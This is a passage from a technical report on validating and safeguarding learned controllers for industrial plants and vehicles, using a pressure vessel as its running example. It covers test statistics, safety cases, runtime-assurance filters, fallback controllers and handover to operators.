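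A search like this finds failures but does not measure how often they happen. For a known hazard, engineers can estimate that frequency by simulating only the dangerous condition and then correcting for its rarity. Suppose a cooling pump fails in one shift in 10,000. If 20 of 1,000 simulated pump failures end in a trip, pump failures cause about two trips per million shifts. An ordinary simulation would need around ten million shifts to produce 20 such trips. This is importance weighting again, but it works well here because the engineers choose the disturbance and can estimate its real frequency from maintenance records.

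### Running alongside the operator, then limited trials

Next, the controller can receive live data and calculate valve commands while the operator stays in charge, which is often called *shadow mode*. This exposes late measurements, missing inputs and conditions that were not in the log. Engineers can also ask the operator about each serious disagreement with the controller while the operator still remembers the reasons.

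Shadow mode is still an open-loop test, even though it uses live data. If the controller would have opened the vent too little, the operator's larger opening keeps the pressure normal, so the error cannot grow. The results are especially misleading for a controller that has learned to repeat the previous valve position. In shadow mode that position comes from the operator, so the controller appears to follow every change one minute late. Once in charge, it would leave the valve where it was. Engineers can learn more from these runs by copying the vessel's state into a simulator every few minutes and letting the controller run the simulated vessel from there.

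The first trials with real authority should be narrow. For example, the controller might adjust the vent by at most five percentage points around the operator's setting, with one familiar product and an operator watching. Before the first trial, the team should write down what would make them stop and how many shifts without problems they need before widening the range. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away each bad result. The monitors and fallback controller must also be working by then.

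Trial results apply only to the version of the controller that was tested. After retraining, the controller may behave differently in situations it used to handle well, so engineers have to repeat the important tests.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

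$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. It takes 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of network to make a low-cost robot arm put a green ball in a basket. After learning from 100 demonstrations, one kind succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 80% to 97%, so it could fail up to about 20% of the time.

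The 40 attempts were not fully independent either, because they came from four separately trained networks, each tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Cowling's totals imply that two of these networks succeeded in only 14 of 20 attempts on ten other arrangements. When Cowling tested the same network twice, the number of successes out of ten differed by two on average.

Choosing a controller from a few runs also introduces error, because lucky candidates are the most likely to be chosen. In one pilot, the best training settings produced nine successes in ten runs, but another network trained with those settings scored six and later eight. Engineers should therefore test the chosen controller again on new runs. They should also check the scoring. Cowling compared the operator's notes with recordings of all 1,340 attempts in the study, found errors in 27, and reduced the number of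 successes from 473 to 463.

If a plant's operators let the relief valve open once in ten years on average, it would take about 30 years of operation without an opening to show with 95% confidence that the controller does no worse. Thirty identical vessels could accumulate that much operation in one year, but only if their failures were independent, and a bad batch of feedstock might affect all of them at once. If the operators' ten-year log contains no openings, their rate could still be as high as about one in three years, so the log is not enough to tell whether the operators or the controller is safer.

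Engineers should count each kind of situation separately. If only two of three hundred clean shifts included a cooling fault, the controller could still fail in up to 78% of such faults. Simulation can supply many more faults, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the real vessel only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### Waymo's fleet record

Waymo has far more evidence than any single plant could collect. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often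 than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over this many miles, the reduction in common kinds of crash is far too large to be due to chance.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The case illustrates that a good average over all miles can hide a weakness in an uncommon situation, though it concerns a whole driving system and Sataua does not blame imitation learning for it. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so the fleet's total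 mileage overstates its experience of freeways, and overstates its experience of closed freeways even more.

Even after 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident, testers could only conclude that such accidents happen at most about 1.1 times per 100 million miles, which is close to the death rate on American roads.

### The safety case

Test results need an argument that connects them to a decision. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, known as AMLAS (2021), divides the argument for a learned component into six parts. For the vessel, they might contain:

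| Part | Evidence for the vessel's controller |
|---|---|
| Scope | The products, feedstocks and pressures for which the controller may act, and the hazards it could contribute to |
| Safety requirements | Measurable duties, such as opening the vent to at least 60% within a minute of reaching 11 bar |
| Data | The audit of the expert records, and the recoveries that engineers added later |
| Learning | Reasons for the method and settings, including every version that the team rejected |
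| Verification | Results on upsets that the developers did not use for training |
| Deployment | Tests on live data, limited trials, monitors and the fallback controller |

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, so it fits a cloned controller well. If engineers used IRL, they also have to justify in the safety case their choice of features, their assumptions about the expert, and the simulator in which they optimised the controller. They should also report which other rewards fitted the log and how the controller performs under them.

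Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement testing. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of learned control lists imitation methods that satisfy constraints even when the controller copies the expert imperfectly, because they leave a safety margin or correct any forbidden action. Such a proof depends on a correct model of the plant and a known limit on the copying error, so the safety case has to include evidence for both.

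UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products and especially self-driving vehicles, requires an independently assessed safety case but does not prescribe a number of test miles. Under the standard, developers should also track safety metrics after release and revise the safety case when events contradict it. Under this approach, an unexpected takeover by the vessel's operator would count as evidence against a claim in the safety case, even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

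ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed. A controller that opens the vent too little because the cooling coil is fouled would be an example, since neither the valve nor the software has broken. Under the standard, developers reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and look for unknown ones, which is the purpose of failure searches and shadow mode.

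Aviation guidance is more cautious about letting automated systems take charge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work together with them, but leaves more autonomous systems for later. Under its guidance, developers should define the operating conditions precisely and show that their data cover them.

IEC 61511 covers the instruments and automatic trips that prevent accidents in process plants. It does not let a plant assume that an ordinary control system will cause dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Proving even that rate from operation alone would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure. The vessel's safety case should therefore assume that the learned controller will sometimes fail, and show that an independent trip can handle those failures.

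In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty under the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in the supply of gas, water or electricity. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including pressure equipment. Whether such AI counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. In the meantime, existing process-safety and pressure-equipment law applies to the vessel whether a person or a controller operates its valves.

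## Safety limits and fallback during operation

The learned controller will sometimes fail, so something else has to keep the vessel below 12 bar. In the usual arrangement, called *runtime assurance*, the learned controller proposes an action, an independent monitor checks it, and a simpler fallback controller takes over if the check fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety guarantee does not depend on what produces the proposals. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly once, and retrain the learned controller without repeating that work.

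The proposals can also come from a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### When the fallback has to take over

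The simplest version, the *Simplex* architecture, switches completely from one controller to the other. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in this report's notation is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if the predicted next state is in } \mathcal{C},\\ \pi_b(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

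Here $\pi$ is the learned controller, $\pi_b$ is the fallback, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. This set is smaller than the set of states currently within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time.

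*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, works through the calculation for a storage tank. The tank overflows at 20 metres, and each metre of height holds 500 cubic metres. Fuel arrives at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. From the moment the automatic shut-off starts, the flow can take two minutes to stop completely, during which up to 40 cubic metres more can enter and raise the level by 0.08 metres. The latest safe level for starting the shut-off is

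$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\max} - \frac{q_{\max}\,t_{\text{close}}}{A} = 20 - \frac{20 \times 2}{500} = 19.92 \text{ metres},$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the maximum inflow, $t_{\text{close}}$ the time needed to stop it, and $A$ the tank's area. If the shut-off started at 20 metres, up to 40 cubic metres of fuel would spill. Because the calculation uses the maximum inflow, it remains valid whatever inflow a learned controller chooses.

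The guidance calls 0.08 metres a bare minimum and mentions extra allowances for surges and for fuel that expands as it warms. Delays and measurement errors need allowances too. If the monitor checks the level only once a minute, the fuel can rise another 0.04 metres before it reacts, and the gauge may read 0.03 metres too low. Allowing for both lowers the switching level to 19.85 metres.

The same reasoning applies to the vessel in the earlier example of compounding errors. A vent opening of $40p-380$ per cent holds the pressure steady at $p$ bar, and each percentage point below that raises the pressure by 0.05 bar over the next minute. A fully open vent can therefore hold the pressure steady at 12 bar at most. At 10.7 bar the drifting controller proposes an opening of 28%, which would raise the pressure to 11.7 bar. The Simplex rule allows this because the fallback can still recover from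 11.7 bar. When the controller proposes 28% again, the monitor predicts 14.7 bar, so the fallback opens the vent fully and the pressure drops to 11.1 bar.

However, if the downstream pipe can only take the flow from a 70% vent opening, the vent cannot stop the pressure from rising once it exceeds 11.25 bar. Taking over at 11.7 bar is then too late, because the pressure reaches 12.6 bar a minute later even with the vent at 70%. The monitor has to reject the first proposal of a 28% opening, at 10.7 bar.

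Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. An *unlatched* system does so as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the two controllers alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. A *latched* system waits for a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, while other systems wait for a person to assess the problem. Waiting for a person is better for the vessel because a controller that has just nearly caused a trip may do so again.

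### Changing the action as little as possible

A *safety filter* adjusts an unsafe proposal just enough to make it safe, instead of replacing it with the fallback's action. One kind uses a *control barrier function* $b(s)$, which is zero or positive in the safe states and negative outside them. For the vessel with an unrestricted vent, $b$ can be $12-p$, the remaining margin in bar. Schoellig and colleagues give a general condition for each step, whose simplest form is

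$$b(s_{t+1}) - b(s_t) \;\ge\; -\kappa\, b(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

The margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\kappa$ per step, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. With $\kappa = 0.2$, it would treat the drifting controller's proposals as follows:

| Pressure (bar) | Proposed opening | Largest permitted rise (bar) | Opening after the filter |
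|---|---|---|---|
| 10.15 | 23% | 0.37 | 23% |
| 10.30 | 24% | 0.34 | 25.2% |
| 10.70 | 28% | 0.26 | 42.8% |
| 11.70 | 28% | 0.06 | 86.8% |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the Simplex rule. A smaller $\kappa$ makes it more cautious. At $\kappa = 1$ it only prevents the pressure from passing 12 bar in the next minute, so it would leave the 28% at 10.7 bar unchanged.

Finding a barrier function is difficult for complicated systems. A *predictive safety filter* avoids this by planning ahead. It searches for a sequence of $T$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. The filter carries out the first action and then plans again. For the vessel, the final set could be a range around 10 bar where engineers have shown that a conventional pressure controller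 works. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending its plans in a circle it can fly safely.

These methods differ in when the computation happens. Engineers can calculate the largest possible safe set in advance on a grid of states, but with 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. A predictive filter needs no grid, but it must solve a planning problem at every step. The vessel has ample time for this because it makes only one decision a minute. For real-time systems with little computing power, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex.

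Both kinds of filter need an adequate model of the plant. In an earlier example, a fouled cooling coil raised the vent opening needed at 10.3 bar from 32% to 45%. If fouling adds the same 13 points at every pressure, a fully open vent can hold only about 11.7 bar. A filter that still uses the clean-coil model would permit an opening of 86.8% at 11.7 bar, and the pressure would reach 12.4 bar. Robust filters allow for a range of possible plant behaviour, but engineers still have to choose a range that includes the real plant's behaviour.

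Filters also need reliable measurements. If the pressure sensor sticks at 10.1 bar, the filter will approve proposals that are dangerous at the real pressure. Auto GCAS checks its own inputs because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The vessel's monitor should have its own pressure sensor and check that readings arrive on time and change plausibly.

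Finally, the valves must be powerful and fast enough to make the correction, as the 70% limit on the vent illustrates, and using them must not create a new hazard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, not on whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. Similarly, a filter could keep the vessel safe overnight by using up the emergency cooling water, leaving none for the morning.

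### A learned reward behind a safety filter in Las Vegas

The self-driving company Motional combined IRL with a safety filter on public roads. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the planner, DriveIRL, which repeats three steps:

1. A hand-written program proposes a set of trajectories along the route, usually 50 to 150, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
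2. The safety filter imagines following each trajectory for one second and then braking firmly, while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. It discards the trajectory if the gap would fall below 1.5 metres.
3. A neural network scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

The filter assumes that the car brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and the vehicle ahead at 3.5. If both are travelling at 10 metres per second, the filter accepts a proposal to keep that speed only if the gap is at least about 17 metres. The guarantee does not hold if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed.

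Only the scoring network learns from human driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it with maximum-entropy IRL on three-fifths of a set of about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, and used the rest for validation and testing. They left out lane changes, so the network learned mainly how to follow other traffic. The network does not have to learn from the records that collisions are bad, because the filter handles collisions separately.

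In 3,000 simulated test scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%, but the vehicle made slightly less progress. During training, the team also removed unsafe trajectories from the proposals before matching each human demonstration to the most similar one. Leaving them in raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6% in a separate set of 1,000 scenarios.

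After tests in simulation and on a closed course, the car drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained safety driver. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver took over in areas where this was mandatory, such as construction zones, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all takeovers were mandatory. This is too little driving to show that the filter helped, because at a rate of two takeovers for undesired behaviour per 8.8 miles, there is about a 21% chance of having no such takeovers in 6.9 miles.

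Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *TreeIRL*, a later paper from Motional, that DriveIRL's filter sometimes rejected every proposal. A planner therefore needs a default action, such as controlled braking, for when this happens. Their system uses a search program to find more suitable proposals and still uses IRL to choose among them. They tested it on more than 500 miles of real driving.

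### Recognising unfamiliar states

Even when a safety filter keeps the pressure within its limits, the learned controller can make poor decisions in conditions absent from the training log. Engineers can detect such conditions by measuring how far the present readings are from the nearest ones in the log, or by training several controllers on the same log and checking how much their proposed actions differ. They then set an alarm threshold using data from normal weeks held out of training.

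False alarms are the main difficulty. If the threshold flags one normal row in a thousand, then at one row a minute the detector raises about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If five unfamiliar events happen in a year and the detector catches them all, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring three flagged rows in a row before raising an alarm would remove some false alarms but delay the response by two minutes.

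Auto GCAS is designed to avoid unnecessary pull-ups. One pilot told researchers that a single one would probably make pilots turn the system off. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, which in test flights was about a second and a half before it was too late to pull up. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift door, where a false alarm is a small nuisance and failing to detect a person is much worse.

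The response to an unfamiliar state should depend on the remaining safety margin, because such a state is not necessarily dangerous. At 10.1 bar with an unusually cold river, the system could notify the operator and restrict the controller to small valve movements. At 11 bar, the fallback should take over.

### Stopping when other controllers disagree

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, turn disagreement between controllers into a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee. Their method, *selective imitation*, is for a controller trained in one setting and used in another where the dynamics differ. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, it works as follows:

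1. Keep every candidate controller that matches all the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose one of them to run.
3. Choose a small group of the others as validators, using records of the states that the expert visited in the new setting.
4. Before each action, compare the running controller with the validators, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose a new feedstock raises the vessel's usual pressure to 10.6 bar. Two controllers that both fit the old log might propose valve openings of 44% and 30%. The operators can't tell from the log which is right, so the system stops before acting. The system would need to round valve positions before comparing them. For experts who act partly at random, the method adds up small differences between the controllers' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a set limit.

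The method has two guarantees. *Completeness* means the controller rarely stops in the original setting. *Soundness* means that in the new setting, its cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same part of the run. The number of validators needed does not depend on run length. To keep both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the maximum, below 10% with a million candidate controllers and 95% confidence, the theorem still requires roughly 50,000 complete runs from the original setting and 470,000 state-only runs from the new one.

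Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version with only 30 complete demonstrations, and an expert took over whenever the controller stopped. With a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, this approach closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the cloned controller and the expert. With the original pendulum, the controller stopped in only 2.4% of runs. For a walking robot with its motor torque cut to 40%, the approach closed 51% of the gap. In four of the five environments, simpler rules based on disagreement did about as well, so choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum.

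The method failed completely when the walking robot was shoved once at the start of a run, because the states that followed looked like those in training. In one version of a video game, it handed over control so late that it did worse than if it had never handed over.

Plants may find the state-only records hard to obtain. A plant has no records of its own for a new feedstock until operators have run the vessel with it. By then, the historian will usually have stored their valve commands too, and engineers can retrain the controller on those. The method is more useful when another company shares its process readings but not its operators' actions.

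The soundness guarantee also does not cover what happens after the stop. A car can often pull over, but the reaction in the vessel continues to release heat after the controller stops sending commands. Stopping is safe only if the fallback starts early enough and can bring the vessel to a safe condition, for example by shutting the feed and keeping the cooling on. Goel and colleagues also analyse handing over to an expert, but assume the expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

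### A monitor that looks for failures

Some monitors check whether a task has already gone wrong. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, September 2026) presents one for robot arms that uses only the task instruction and camera images. It estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. The team first trained it on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, then on a small number of labelled runs.

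| Result | Real robot packing reels | Simulated robot sorting tools |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 15 of 18 | 11 of 12 |
| Successful recoveries after detection | 13 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Tasks completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |

Each check took about a fifth of a second. The monitor missed 3 of the 18 failures on the real robot, but with so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. It had no false triggers in 80 trials, which is encouraging, but the true false-trigger rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

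A harder test on recorded runs gave weaker results. Average precision, which combines how many failures a monitor detects with how many of its alarms are correct, was 45.9% after training on 52 labelled runs and 72.0% after 100. A monitor like this is useful when the robot can pick up a dropped reel and try again, but it cannot replace the vessel's independent trip, which has to act before the failure happens.

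### Handing over to people

An operator who takes over has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it before recovery becomes impossible. For the storage tank, the British guidance allows five minutes for this and sets the operator's alarm at 19.72 metres, 0.2 metres below the automatic shut-off. It advises planning for the slowest realistic response, including that of a new operator or an experienced one who has never seen this alarm. A plant that uses an ordinary alarm as a layer of protection must assume that the alarm fails at least one time in ten.

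Learned control may make this harder, because operators who rarely touch the vent lose practice. The plant should run regular drills and let operators control the vessel by hand on some shifts. During a handover, the display should show the reason for the alarm, the controller's latest valve moves and the time left. If only two minutes are left, the fallback should act first, and the operator can take over once the vessel is stable.

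### Extending the controller's authority and retesting after changes

After the first limited trials, engineers can widen the controller's authority one condition at a time, first by allowing a larger range of vent openings, then by adding another product, then by including nights with fewer staff. Every intervention by the filter or fallback should count against the learned controller, as operator takeovers do. If an intervention is unexplained, engineers should reduce the controller's authority until they find the cause.

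Retraining the controller does not invalidate the monitor's proof if the proof covers every action the new controller could propose. A new valve, sensor, feedstock or cooling coil can invalidate it. After such a change, engineers have to check the plant model, the switching threshold and the alarm for unfamiliar states, and deliberately trigger a takeover to confirm the fallback still works. They should do the same after changing the monitor's software.

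A simple equipment change can make an old threshold unsafe. If a new pump fills the storage tank at 1,800 cubic metres an hour, 60 cubic metres can enter during the two-minute shut-off. The old shut-off setting of 19.92 metres leaves room for only 40, so the tank could spill 20 cubic metres even if the monitor and valve work as designed. The shut-off setting has to move down to 19.88 metres, and the operator's alarm to 19.58 metres.
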